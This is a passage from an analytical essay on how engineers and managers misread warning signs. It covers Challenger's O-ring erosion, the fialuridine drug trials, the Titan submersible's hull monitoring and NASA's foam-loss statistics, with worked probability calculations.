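NASA officials claimed a larger margin. According to Feynman, they cited "a safety factor of three" because erosion on one flight had reached a third of the ring's radius, and a ring had to be cut a full radius deep to fail. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, gave the Commission a factor of two and a half. He divided 0.125 inch, a depth at which a ring had sealed in another test, by the 0.053 inch of erosion seen on STS-2. His questioner pointed out that the launch reviews had relied on a limit of 0.095 inch and a worst expected erosion of 0.090 inch, a margin of about 5 percent. The larger factors come mostly from comparing the ring's limit with the worst damage already seen instead of the worst expected.

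Besides the arithmetic, Feynman objected to the idea that a partly eroded O-ring had a safety factor. Suppose engineers design a bridge to bear three times its expected load, to allow for overloads and hidden flaws in the steel. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the design did not allow for any crack under that load. Nobody had designed the O-rings to erode either. Erosion meant the joint was behaving in a way the designers had not foreseen, so the depth of erosion on one flight was a poor guide to the depth on the next.

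This would be too strong as a general rule, because some parts wear safely for years. Feynman allows for such cases in discussing the shuttle's main engines. He writes that aviation regulators were considering rules that would give credit for the time a cracked turbine blade takes to break, but only where engineers had analyzed the cracking with known models and within a known range of experience. The O-rings did not meet that condition, because the strength of the gas jet depended on holes in the putty that nobody could predict.

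### Gas past the ring

In August 1984, mission 41-D returned with a nozzle ring that showed both erosion and blow-by. Mission 51-C launched on January 24, 1985, with its joints at 53 °F, the coldest launch until then. Gas got past the primary ring in two field joints, and for the first time it heated a secondary ring. Boisjoly found the grease between the rings "jet black" over more than 100 degrees of arc around the joint. Chemical analysis found burned putty and O-ring material in the grease.

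Thiokol told Marshall in February that the cold had made blow-by more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way, but it called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". An 18-page analysis had been cut to a one-page chart by the time it reached headquarters on February 21. The chart left out temperature and justified flying by "limited exposure and redundancy", although NASA had formally stopped counting on the backup two years earlier. According to *Power to Explore*, Thiokol's engineers had even taken the damage to the secondary ring as proof that the joint had a working backup.

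Mission 51-B flew on April 29, 1985. Thiokol took apart the left nozzle joint in June and found that the primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inch, well over half its thickness. The secondary ring had sealed but lost 0.032 inch. By then, a revised model had lowered the predicted maximum loss to 0.070 inch, less than half of what the primary had lost. Mulloy told the Commission that this case "was not in the model", because 0.090 inch was the most a ring could lose if it sealed.

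Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked whether the analysis of the field joint was suspect too if 51-B had shown that the analysis of the nozzle joint was no good. Mulloy answered that the ring on 51-B had probably never been able to seal. Before each launch, technicians checked the seals by pumping gas into the space between the two rings. On 51-B's nozzle joints they had used 100 psi. Putty can hold back that much pressure by itself, which would have hidden a bad primary ring. A check at 200 psi would blow through the putty and expose the fault, and technicians were already using that pressure on the field joints.

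This account of one ring is plausible, but it was poor evidence that the other joints were safe. The field joints on 51-C had passed a check at 200 psi, and gas still got past two of their primary rings. On 51-G, in June 1985, both nozzle joints had blow-by after technicians had checked them at 200 psi. The check also pushed the primary ring the wrong way, toward the propellant and away from the gap it was supposed to seal. According to the U.S. House committee report, engineers at NASA and Thiokol had already recognized this. A ring that passed the check was intact, but it still had to move across its groove in time to seal the gap.

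Mulloy later changed his mind about 51-B. Two years after he testified, he said in an interview that if there had been a fatal error of engineering judgment, it was accepting a destroyed primary ring and a damaged secondary ring as fit to fly.

### Why the effect of cold was hard to see

The stronger leak check caused damage of its own. Gas at 200 psi blew holes in the putty, and at launch those holes aimed jets at the rings. The Commission compiled the share of flights with O-ring anomalies at each pressure:

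| Leak-check pressure | Field joints | Nozzle joints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 psi | 14% of 7 flights | 12% of 8 flights |
| 100 psi | 0% of 2 flights | 56% of 8 flights |
| 200 psi | 56% of 15 flights | 88% of 8 flights |

(56 percent of eight flights is not a whole number, so some of these figures must be slightly off.)

Miller at Marshall and Brian Russell at Thiokol both suspected the leak check by April 1984. Thiokol and NASA kept testing at the higher pressure anyway, to be sure of finding a bad ring. The putty's manufacturer had also stopped making it, and from the summer of 1983 the boosters flew with a replacement that was harder to pack and protected less against heat.

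Both changes came before the first cold launches. No shuttle had flown with its joints below 66 °F until 41-B, which was also the first flight with the 200 psi check on all its field joints. Anyone who noticed damage on the cold flights therefore had another, well-understood explanation for it. Neither NASA nor Thiokol did the statistical analysis that might have separated the effect of the cold from the effect of the changes.

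Then 61-A flew on October 30, 1985, with its joints at 75 °F, and had blow-by in two field joints. Mulloy later told the Commission that he couldn't find a correlation with temperature, since O-rings had had problems on warm days as well as cold ones. Three ground firings also seemed to support him, because the motors had joints at 40, 45 and 49 °F and showed no O-ring damage. But engineers had patched the putty in these motors by hand, as in other test motors, so the firings were a poor test of how cold affected a flight joint.

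Counting eroded rings was a poor measure of the danger, because a ring could come back unmarked from a joint that had almost failed to seal in time. A hole in the putty let gas burn the primary ring, but it also let the gas push the ring into place early. In tests after the accident, putty without a hole kept gas away from the ring for half a second at 75 °F and for nearly two seconds at 20 °F. By then the gap the ring had to seal would have been almost or fully open.

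In early 1985, after 51-C, Thiokol made a more direct measurement. Its engineers squeezed pieces of O-ring between metal plates as tightly as the joint would, then pulled the plates apart about as far and as fast as the joint opens. They recorded whether the rubber sprang back quickly enough to stay in contact:

- At 100 °F, it never lost contact.
- At 75 °F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds.
- At 50 °F, it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

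The joint opened fully in 0.6 seconds, and even at 75 °F the rubber was too slow to follow the metal without gas pressure pushing it. This helps explain the blow-by on 61-A. A seal that is marginal at 75 °F will sometimes leak on a warm day and will be worse on a cold one, so a warm-day leak is not evidence that cold is harmless.

The test was seriously limited because it used no gas and Thiokol had designed it to study the secondary ring. Russell sent the results to Marshall on August 9 and assured Marshall that Thiokol had no reason to expect the primary ring to fail once ignition was over. He also wrote that the secondary ring would seal during the first 170 milliseconds, was less likely to seal between 170 and 330, and had only a slight chance of sealing after that.

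The missing experiment combined an opening gap with gas pressure. Investigators built two small rigs to run it in 1986. When a ring started out tightly squeezed, with a gap of only 0.004 inch, it didn't seal consistently without blow-by until the temperature reached 55 °F. Thiokol had been firing small rocket motors at sections of O-ring since the spring of 1984, so it could probably have run a similar test before the accident.

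### A launch constraint that stopped no launch

In July 1985, after flight 51-B, Mulloy and Marshall's problem committee put a launch constraint on the nozzle joint, the formal hold that Marshall failed to report to the next level of the program. By Marshall's written definition, a constraint lasted until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it "will not occur" on the next flight. Mulloy described a looser practice to the Commission, in which a constraint meant presenting the latest damage at the flight readiness review and asking whether it was within past experience. He waived the constraint for each of the next six flights and, by his own testimony, for Challenger's last flight.

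The stronger leak check gave Mulloy a reason to expect that 51-B's failure would not recur. But 61-B flew in November, after the change, and gas got past a nozzle ring again. Mulloy told headquarters that the flight had no anomalies. He later admitted that because NASA had accepted and even expected erosion, it no longer treated erosion as something to resolve before the next launch.

Boisjoly took 51-B as a warning about every joint. The Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials* prints in full the memo he sent on July 31, 1985, to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. He wrote that it had been a mistake to fly "without fear of failure" while engineers looked for a remedy. If the same thing happened in a field joint "(and it could)", the outcome would be "a jump ball", because the secondary ring could not keep up as the joint opened. He warned that the result would be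 loss of life. An unofficial team had been working on the seals since July 19, but he called it "essentially nonexistent" and asked for people to be assigned full time.

Boisjoly argued that a ring could fail to seal, which made the erosion limit irrelevant, and that the field joint was the worst place for this to happen. His argument did not depend on why 51-B's ring had failed. Given the blow-by on 51-C, he read the evidence better than Mulloy did. He did not mention temperature or ask Thiokol to stop flying.

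Marshall and Thiokol briefed headquarters on August 19. By their count, 5 of 111 primary rings in field joints had eroded, as had 12 of 47 in nozzle joints. They still rated the field joint as the greater concern because its secondary ring might not seal, but they concluded that flying was safe if every joint passed a leak check at 200 psi. According to *Power to Explore*, Marshall had evidently told Thiokol to delete a sentence about low temperatures making the problem worse. The Commission thought the history in the briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight, even without that sentence.

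Three days later Thompson recommended a quick remedy in another memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces. He proposed using rings 0.292 inch thick instead of 0.280, with the thickest available shims, which would nearly double the squeeze on the rubber in his example. Thiokol did not adopt the remedy in time. Thompson told the Commission that some people feared workers would confuse two rings of nearly the same size.

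His remedy might have made a cold launch more dangerous. In the 1986 rig tests, rings with a looser starting gap of 0.020 inch usually sealed even at 25 °F, while tightly squeezed ones did not. A tightly squeezed ring fills its groove, so gas can't get behind it to push it into place, and cold rubber is slow to shrink back and make room. Nobody seems to have tested the thicker rings this way, and they would at least have had more rubber to lose to erosion. But like the fairings at Tacoma, his remedy addressed damage people had already seen and would not necessarily have prevented a new kind of failure.

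By December, Marshall's director of engineering wanted to clear problems open for six months or more. On December 10 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring items, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked Russell why he had recommended this, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy and his colleague Lawrence Wear said they rejected the request. But on January 23, 1986, someone at Marshall marked the problem closed in the tracking system. Mulloy called this an error and told the Commission it was why the O-rings did not come up as an open constraint in the flight readiness review for Challenger's last mission. The January 23 entry cannot be the reason, because headquarters had already certified the flight on January 15. According to *Power to Explore*, Mulloy's presentation at that review listed no major problems.

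## Fialuridine and the Titan submersible: a harmless explanation and an alarm without a calibrated limit

In 1993, doctors tested a hepatitis drug called fialuridine on 15 people, and it killed five of them. Their warning sign was harder to interpret than the shuttle's burned O-rings, which engineers knew were damaged, because the blood test that usually reveals liver damage can also show that a patient is getting better.

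### A bad blood test that could be good news

The doctors hoped that fialuridine would control chronic hepatitis B, a viral infection that gradually scars the liver. The drug is a nucleoside analog, a molecule that resembles one of the building blocks of DNA. When a virus copies its DNA, it takes up the drug in place of the real building block, and the copying stalls.

Liver cells contain enzymes called aminotransferases, which leak into the blood when the cells die. A high reading normally means something is harming the liver. In chronic hepatitis B, though, the immune system sometimes attacks the infected cells and clears the virus, causing a temporary rise in the enzymes called a flare. The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995) explains that flares often accompany spontaneous recovery, which happens in 2.5 to 25 percent of patients. They also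 occur in patients who respond to interferon, then the only approved drug.

In the first trial of fialuridine, most of the patients with hepatitis B had their virus fall below the detectable level, and several patients' enzymes rose significantly. The investigators counted the rises as signs of success, not side effects. They had some support for this, since patients in the trial without hepatitis B showed only very modest rises. In the next trial, 24 patients took the drug for 28 days. Nine lost all detectable virus, at least for a time, eight had flares, and the side effects were mild.

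The trouble with a flare as evidence is easiest to see in Bayes' rule. Treat poisoning and recovery as rival explanations of a rise in enzymes:

$$\frac{P(\text{poisoning}\mid\text{rise})}{P(\text{recovery}\mid\text{rise})} = \frac{P(\text{poisoning})}{P(\text{recovery})}\times\frac{P(\text{rise}\mid\text{poisoning})}{P(\text{rise}\mid\text{recovery})}.$$

If a rise is about equally likely either way, the last fraction is close to 1, and a doctor who sees a rise should barely change her mind. Ten more rises add little evidence, because each multiplies the odds by about 1. The falling virus counts showed that the drug worked, but they weren't evidence that it was safe, because a drug can suppress a virus and poison the liver at the same time.

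The flares may well have been genuine. Aminotransferase levels were a poor warning of liver failure, since they could rise when the treatment worked and hardly changed when fialuridine eventually destroyed patients' livers.

The deaths after the early trials were just as ambiguous. Three patients from the first fialuridine trial died within six months of taking the drug, two of liver failure and one of an inflamed pancreas. All three had serious underlying disease, and the investigators, who heard about only two of the deaths, blamed causes other than the drug. Only four patients had taken a second two-week course, and all three who died were among them.

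The Institute of Medicine still thought that underlying disease or newer medicines were the likelier causes. Its conclusion looks a little generous. For patients with HIV, like those in this trial, it assumed a death rate of 10 to 20 percent a year. Even at the top of that range, about one in ten would die within six months, and the chance that at least three of a given four would do so is roughly 0.4 percent. (This calculation picks out the worst-hit group after the fact and assumes that the four were no sicker than the rest, so the true figure is less damning.)

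Patient 4D, a 59-year-old man, died four months after finishing the 28-day course. He had had his gallbladder removed in the meantime, which made the cause of his death harder to identify. But he also had an inflamed pancreas, a fatty liver and a build-up of lactic acid in his blood, a pattern now recognized as fialuridine poisoning. The investigators discussed his death with the sponsor, the ethics board, military pathologists and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They told the next group of patients that the drug might have killed him, though the consent form did not list death as a risk.

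### Why four weeks of treatment looked safe

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have their own DNA, and an enzyme called DNA polymerase gamma copies it. The review article *2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery* explains that the active form of fialuridine inhibits this enzyme, so the amount of mitochondrial DNA falls. At first, the cell survives on the copies it already has.

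Suppose that the drug stops all replacement, that half of the copies wear out every four weeks, and that a cell fails when only a fifth of them remain. (I.e. the numbers are for illustration; nobody measured them in these patients.) The number of copies after $t$ weeks is

$$N(t) = N_0\,2^{-t/4},$$

and the cell fails at

$$t = 4\log_2 5 \approx 9.3 \text{ weeks}.$$

At four weeks the cell still has half its copies and works normally. A four-week trial would therefore show no harm whether it had twenty patients or a thousand.

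The actual damage was more complicated. Patient 4D took the drug for only 28 days, and patients in the last trial kept getting worse after they stopped, probably because some of the drug had become part of their mitochondrial DNA. The drug also stayed in the body longer than anyone knew. The original laboratory method gave a half-life of one to four hours, while a more sensitive method gave 28 to 30 hours. After a day, less than 2 percent of a dose is left if the half-life is four hours, but more than half is left if it is 29 hours, so daily doses build up. Researchers did not have the more sensitive method working until mid-June 1993.

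The investigators had limited the earlier trials to four weeks as a precaution, because they had little animal data on longer treatment. The limit also kept them from seeing the delayed effect under controlled conditions. According to *Evidence-based selection of training compounds for use in the mechanism-based integrated prediction*, studies in mice, rats, dogs and primates gave no indication that the drug would harm human livers. The article *TGN1412* reports that animals tolerated doses a hundred times the human dose.

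The last trial, at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), was supposed to run for 24 weeks. For the first eight weeks, patients had mild side effects and their virus levels fell sharply. From the ninth week the side effects got worse, and by mid-June three patients were off the drug. On June 25 one of the three went into liver failure, 17 days after stopping. The investigators remembered patient 4D and ended the trial the next day. Of the ten patients who had taken the drug for more than two months, seven developed severe poisoning. Five died, and the other two probably survived only because they got liver transplants.

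### Could the investigators have known?

The Institute of Medicine concluded that they could not. It found no negligence, and no information before or during the last trial that should reasonably have led anyone to prevent it. An NIH panel had already called the deaths "an unavoidable accident" (BioCentury, *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU*, 1994). The FDA disagreed, and formally warned the investigators and sponsors that they had violated reporting and protocol requirements, and that following those requirements could have led to more cautious trials.

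An FDA task force wanted sponsors to assume that the drug had caused every harmful event in current and former patients. The Institute of Medicine objected that this ignores other information, and it worried more generally about abandoning drugs that would turn out to be safe and effective. The institute also found that comparing deaths with the expected number probably would not have stopped the last trial. It assumed that 2 to 4 percent of hepatitis B patients without HIV die each year. At that rate, about 0.25 to 0.5 deaths would be expected among 24 such patients in six months, so one death like patient 4D's would not stand out.

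Critics had a better argument from a study of healthy volunteers. In March and April 1993 Eli Lilly, which had taken over the drug's development, gave fialuridine to 16 people, and enzymes rose several-fold in two of them after the second dose. Neither had hepatitis B, so these rises could not have been flares of the disease. The Institute of Medicine replied that both volunteers felt well and had taken only 10 milligrams by then, while patients in earlier trials had apparently tolerated 100 to more than 1,000. One volunteer's enzymes returned to normal even though he took three more doses.

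This is a reasonable defense of not stopping every trial, but it depends partly on the earlier patients having tolerated the drug, which was in doubt. The volunteers' results removed the harmless explanation for the earlier rises, and could at least have justified treating a few patients for several months before the others started. The Institute of Medicine itself recommends that sponsors consider whether they have enough evidence of safety to enroll a large group at once. It also recommends independent monitoring wherever doctors might mistake a drug's harm for the effects of the disease or of its cure, though it doubts that any of its proposals would have changed the outcome much.

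### An alarm set on other hulls

The submersible Titan imploded on June 18, 2023, on its way down to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. Its operator, OceanGate, had designed and built it with a pressure hull made of a five-inch-thick carbon fiber cylinder with titanium ends. Titan had reached the wreck on 13 earlier dives.

OceanGate had no easy way to inspect this hull. Its staff told investigators that ultrasonic scanning was impractical because the wall was so thick, and an outer coating hid the surface. The company relied instead on a monitoring system with eight acoustic sensors to detect small cracks and 16 strain gauges to measure how much the wall deformed under pressure. A sound above a set level counted as a "hit". According to *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), 30 hits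 in a dive gave the pilot a yellow warning, and 50 gave a red one, at which point the pilot was supposed to abort.

Listening for cracks was a reasonable idea. In 2019, people aboard Titan heard cracking sounds on several dives with its first hull, and an employee then found a crack in the hull. In August 2020, OceanGate stopped a pressure test of a one-third scale model at 2,500 meters because the readings showed that the model was about to fail.

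But OceanGate then changed how it built the hull. Wrinkles in the carbon fiber had probably weakened the scale models, so the company made the new cylinder as five one-inch layers, curing each in an oven before gluing on the next. It pressure-tested the finished hull to a simulated 4,200 meters, and the hull survived. But it never built a scale model this way, and it never tested a hull of this kind to failure. The limits of 30 and 50 hits came from the old cracked hull and the earlier models, and people applied them to a different situation, as others had with the O-ring erosion limit.

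### The bang after dive 80

On July 15, 2022, as Titan was returning from its 80th dive, people inside it and in a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. The sensors recorded a burst of acoustic activity, and several strain gauges jumped. Staff and passengers were told that the hull had shifted in its metal cradle. OceanGate's chief executive looked at the data and told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens."

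He had the evidence he needed, but in an unhelpful form. Water pressure increases in proportion to depth, and a sound hull deforms in proportion to the pressure, so to a good approximation

$$\varepsilon = c\,d,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the strain, $d$ the depth and $c$ a constant for each gauge. Plotted against depth, the readings from every dive should fall on the same straight line. OceanGate plotted strain and depth side by side against time. The curves then also depend on how fast the submersible sinks and how long it stays at the bottom, which makes it hard to compare one dive with another.

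After the disaster, the NTSB plotted the same data against depth. Through dive 80 the lines were straight. On the next three dives, some of them bent in the first 500 meters and then straightened. The investigators concluded that the glue between at least two layers had probably failed. Near the surface the separated layers deformed somewhat independently, but deeper down the pressure squeezed them together until they behaved like a solid wall.

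A shift in the cradle could explain the noise and perhaps the jump in the gauge readings, but it would hardly explain why the wall responded differently on every later dive. So, unlike the doctors, OceanGate could have tested its harmless explanation with data it already had.

The fact that the readings looked normal at depth was not much comfort, since resistance to squeezing is different from resistance to bending. A wall's bending stiffness grows with the cube of its thickness. The wreckage had separations between layers 1 and 2 and between layers 3 and 4, which divide a five-inch wall into pieces one, two and two inches thick. If the pieces could slide freely, the wall would keep only

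$$\frac{1^3+2^3+2^3}{5^3} = \frac{17}{125} \approx 14\%$$

of its original bending stiffness. This is a worst case, because investigators couldn't tell how far one of the separations had spread before the implosion. Still, it shows how a hull could compress almost normally and yet be much closer to buckling, which is how the NTSB thinks Titan failed.

### Which reading means stop?

Titan's alarm did not detect the damage. The acoustic sensors picked up activity on the dives after the bang, but never the kind that would trigger a warning. Three of the eight sensors recorded nothing on any 2022 dive for which data survive. The system also ignored hits at the surface, where the NTSB believes the damage occurred.

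To set a limit, engineers need to know how likely a hull is to fail on its next dive given a particular reading. They can learn this only from hulls that produced such readings and then broke, or from a theory checked against such hulls. If one type of hull makes 200 sounds in the hour before it collapses and another makes five, a limit of 50 would protect only the first crew. OceanGate had never broken a hull of its new type, so it could not know which type it had. This was the main problem, and better sensors would not have solved it. A single test would not have been enough either, because strength varied a great deal even within one hull. Samples from the trimmed ends of Titan's cylinder failed under shear at between 6,920 and 12,050 pounds per square inch.

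The NTSB rightly says that OceanGate should have retired the hull immediately after dive 80, but the company could not have worked out from the strain data how many dives were left. Titan reached the wreck twice more with no further visible change. The investigators think it suffered additional damage before the final dive, possibly when it stood outdoors through a Canadian winter or when a ship towed it for about 2,900 miles across open ocean. The monitoring system ran only during dives, so it would not have recorded damage from either.

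The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) calls the disaster preventable. The primary causes it lists include OceanGate's excessive reliance on the monitoring system, the company's failure to analyze the data meaningfully, and the lack of any analysis of how many dives the hull could survive.

Fialuridine adds a different problem to the errors at Tacoma and NASA, because recovery and poisoning could produce the same sign. Seeing more of it would not have told the doctors which was happening. Titan adds another problem. A careful analyst could have seen that the hull had changed, but without tests to failure could not have said how much change was too much.

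## What a run of safe outcomes proves

Titan reached the wreck twice more after the loud bang that probably came from damage to its hull. Anyone who trusted the hull could have cited those two dives as evidence that it was sound.

NASA used the same kind of argument about foam on October 31, 2002, at the flight readiness review for the mission STS-113. Three weeks earlier, the bipod ramp had shed a large piece during the launch of STS-112. Jerry Smelser, who managed the external tank project, showed the meeting a slide, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reproduces. It stated that foam had not dangerously damaged an orbiter in 112 flights, "including 3 known flights with bipod ramp foam loss". Written out, the argument has three premises:

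1. The fault has happened before.
2. No disaster followed.
3. The next case will be like the earlier ones.

A run of safe outcomes is often much weaker evidence of safety than it feels. Relying on one isn't foolish, and people do it whenever they drive over an old bridge.

### What 24 safe flights can show

The shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger's last launch and brought every crew home. Suppose an engineer thinks the O-ring problem is either tolerable, destroying one flight in 1,000, or dangerous, destroying one in 25. She can compare how likely 24 safe flights would be in each case:

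$$\frac{0.999^{24}}{0.96^{24}} = \frac{0.976}{0.375} \approx 2.6.$$

If she started out undecided, she should now put the odds at 2.6 to 1 that the problem is tolerable rather than dangerous. That leaves a 28 percent chance that it is dangerous, and a risk of about 1.2 percent on the next flight. She would need 76 safe flights to raise those odds to 20 to 1.

Even this is too generous, because it counts the safe landings and ignores the burned rings. Feynman pointed out that if the chance of disaster were not tiny, a reasonable number of flights would be enough to show troubles and near failures. Suppose, using rates invented for illustration, that a sound joint burns a ring on one flight in 50 and an unsound joint on one flight in five. A single burned ring then multiplies the odds that the joint is unsound by ten, which easily outweighs the evidence from all 24 safe landings. Someone who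 records that flight as "nothing happened" leaves out the stronger evidence.

Feynman found that working engineers at NASA and its contractors put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he wrote, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The first 24 flights, all safe, favored the managers' figure by a factor of only 1.3, while the loss of the 25th favored the engineers' figure by a factor of 1,000.

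So the managers could not have got their figure from the shuttle's own record, and other rockets had failed far more often than it implied. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that great care might get the rate below 1 in 100.

IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traces the low figures to a series of studies that NASA needed before it could launch Galileo, a plutonium-powered space probe. The first contractor, J. H. Wiggins, found that solid rockets had failed catastrophically in between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34 launches. The committee overseeing the study used "engineering judgment" to reduce this to 1 in 1,000 for each booster, then added 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. In 1983 a second contractor, Teledyne, complained that the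 reduction had no quantitative justification and estimated about 1 in 100. Two years later, NASA's Johnson Space Center assigned a probability of 1 in 100,000 to a rupture of the booster's case or joints, which is roughly what destroyed Challenger.

Five weeks after the Challenger accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a House committee that putting the chance of losing a shuttle on each flight at 1 in 1,000 was probably "a little pessimistic". He preferred 1 in 100,000, and added that this was the design objective. If he had been right, the chance of losing a shuttle in the first 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000. NASA seems to have been using a design target as an estimate of the actual risk.

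NASA had a reason to distrust calculated risks, but the failure of one elaborate calculation was a poor reason to set aside a simple count of rockets that had blown up. During the Apollo program, General Electric estimated the chance of landing a man on the moon and bringing him back at less than 5 percent. NASA's administrator feared the damage if the estimate became public, and ended the work. Apollo went on to land six crews.

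Feynman's analysis of the shuttle's main engines shows how to learn from a track record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three in the second. He gave credit for the improvement but still thought it reasonable to expect at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so the risk is 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before adding the risk from problems that engineers already knew about and had not solved. Engineers at Marshall estimated the total risk at 1 in 300, and NASA's management estimated it at 1 in 100,000.

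### Counting flights or counting foam losses

Another way to judge a clean record is to ask how large a risk it could be hiding. If each trial has a probability $p$ of disaster, then $n$ trials in a row are safe with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this falls to 5 percent:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Any greater risk would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of producing such a clean record. For large $n$ the bound is close to $3/n$. The result for foam depends heavily on what one counts:

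| What one counts | Safe cases | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flights, according to NASA's slide | 112 | 2.6% per flight |
| Bipod foam losses before Columbia's last flight | 6 | 39% per loss |
| Bipod foam losses, according to NASA's slide | 3 | 63% per loss |

(The slide's 112 is slightly too high. STS-113 was itself the 112th flight, and Challenger's last never got as far as reentry. The bound hardly changes.)

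Only a flight that lost foam could test whether losing foam was dangerous. Similarly, if a circus gives 112 performances over the same safety net and acrobats fall into it three times, the net has passed three tests. The other 109 performances show that the acrobats rarely fall, but not whether the net would catch them.

The number of flights does matter when deciding whether to launch, because it reflects both how rarely foam comes off and how much harm it does. Even then, a bound of 2.6 percent allows for one disaster in every 38 flights. Once foam had come off Columbia on January 16, 2003, the rarity of foam loss no longer mattered. The managers needed to know how likely the loss was to cause a disaster, and the three harmless cases on the slide could not rule out a probability above 50 percent.

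The 39 percent figure is an upper bound, not an estimate, and the true risk may have been far lower. Six harmless foam losses are also what one would see if foam could never hurt the shuttle. The record alone couldn't show how dangerous foam was, so somebody would have had to find out how hard it can hit and how strong an impact a wing can withstand.

Foam loss probably tested the orbiter fewer than six times. On STS-112 the foam hit a booster, so it did not test the orbiter. Two earlier flights that lost bipod foam, STS-62 and STS-50, were also very different tests. The piece missing after STS-62 measured one inch by three, while the one from STS-50 was about 26 inches by 10 and was followed by the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history.

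All these bounds hold only if $p$ stays the same from one trial to the next. If conditions change, the old trials measured a different $p$. Without a theory relating risk to temperature, a thousand safe launches at 70 °F put no limit on the risk at 31 °F.

### The 99 percent estimate

At the same review for STS-113, the safety office at NASA headquarters presented a report estimating a 99 percent probability that the next flight would not lose foam from the same area, although nobody had repaired anything since STS-112. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later called the calculation "a sleight-of-hand effort".

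The office used a window of 61 flights, beginning after the last bipod loss it knew of before STS-112, and treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to shed foam. One loss among 122 ramps is 0.8 percent, which is presumably where the 99 percent came from. Correcting the count takes four steps:

- Nobody had ever seen a right ramp lose foam, so the left ramps should stand alone. One loss in 61 flights is 1.6 percent.
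- The window excluded earlier known losses in 1983, 1990 and 1992. With those restored, there were four losses in 111 flights, or 3.6 percent.
- Only 71 of the 111 flights had pictures good enough to show whether the left ramp was intact. Four in 71 is 5.6 percent.
- Those pictures contained two more losses, which NASA had missed. Six in 71 is 8.5 percent.

Counting Columbia's last flight, bipod foam came off on seven of 72 flights, or about 10 percent. With so few losses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 19 percent. NASA had been about to fly two missions before finishing its study of the foam. At 8.5 percent per flight, the rate before Columbia's last flight, the chance of at least one more bipod loss was 16 percent, while the safety office's estimate implied 2 percent.

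Anyone can make a hazard look rare by starting the count just after it last occurred. Dropping old flights can be justified if, for example, a redesign has cured the problem, but according to Smelser's slide, the design had not changed over the last 60 tanks. The board found that it had. Both of the losses that NASA had missed, in October 1992 and March 1994, also fell within the period the office had chosen.

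Treating a flight without pictures as a flight without foam loss was the least defensible step. Missing pictures can also create patterns in the recorded losses. Five of the seven losses were on Columbia, and the board at first thought NASA had overlooked something about that orbiter. It then found that cameras had captured the ramp on 26 of Columbia's 28 missions but on only 14 of Discovery's 30. Even after allowing for this difference in coverage, chance alone would give Columbia five or more of the seven losses only about one time in 20.

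### The teleconference of January 27, 1986

The engineers who tried to stop Challenger's launch disputed the assumption that the next flight would be like the earlier ones. On the afternoon of January 27, they heard that the temperature at the launch site might drop to 18 °F overnight. Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, called a meeting, and the engineers agreed that this was far below anything they had data for. By 8:45 that evening, they had faxed their charts to NASA and were on the phone with managers at Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center.

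Roger Boisjoly argued that cold would slow the rings down, and they might not seal before the joint opened. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that sealing with a cold ring was like trying to push a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack. His main evidence was the blow-by on 51-C, the flight at 53 °F. Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, then presented Thiokol's recommendation not to launch below 53 °F.

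NASA's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. He knew only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Someone pointed out that 61-A had also had blow-by, at 75 °F. Boisjoly answered that 51-C had had much more. According to Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002), 51-C had black grease over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees, while 61-A had light gray grease over 30 to 40 degrees.

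George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he would not launch against it. Mulloy said the data did not change the existing case for flying, which relied on only one working seal in each joint. Thiokol's charts implied that a cold primary ring might fail and leave only the secondary, but he judged that the secondary would still seal the joint. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about 30. Somebody brought up the test in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inch cut out of it. This reassured the managers, although it had no bearing on whether a cold ring would move in time. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Four managers then decided in favor of launching.

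Lund, one of the four, testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Normally, Thiokol had to prove that it was ready. The participants disagreed about whether the burden of proof had been reversed. Brian Russell, also of Thiokol, thought the discussion was much like an ordinary flight readiness review.

If Lund was right, he had accepted a standard that no honest engineer could have met. When Feynman questioned Boisjoly at the hearings, he said that if Boisjoly had proved that all the seals would fail, he would have been wrong, because five of them didn't. The boosters had six field joints, and Challenger broke up because one leaked. Boisjoly agreed with Feynman, and said the whole basis of his argument that night was his fear that the cold would "put us in another regime".

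The recommendation had its own weakness, because making 53 °F the limit meant treating survival at that temperature as good enough, even though the flight at 53 °F had come closer to disaster in a field joint than any other. Robison and colleagues explain that the engineers thought no shuttle should fly until someone had found and fixed the problem. NASA had already decided in August to keep flying, so the engineers used the lowest temperature they had experience with. They could also have cited the booster's certification, which according to the same article went down only to 40 °F.

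### The flights without damage

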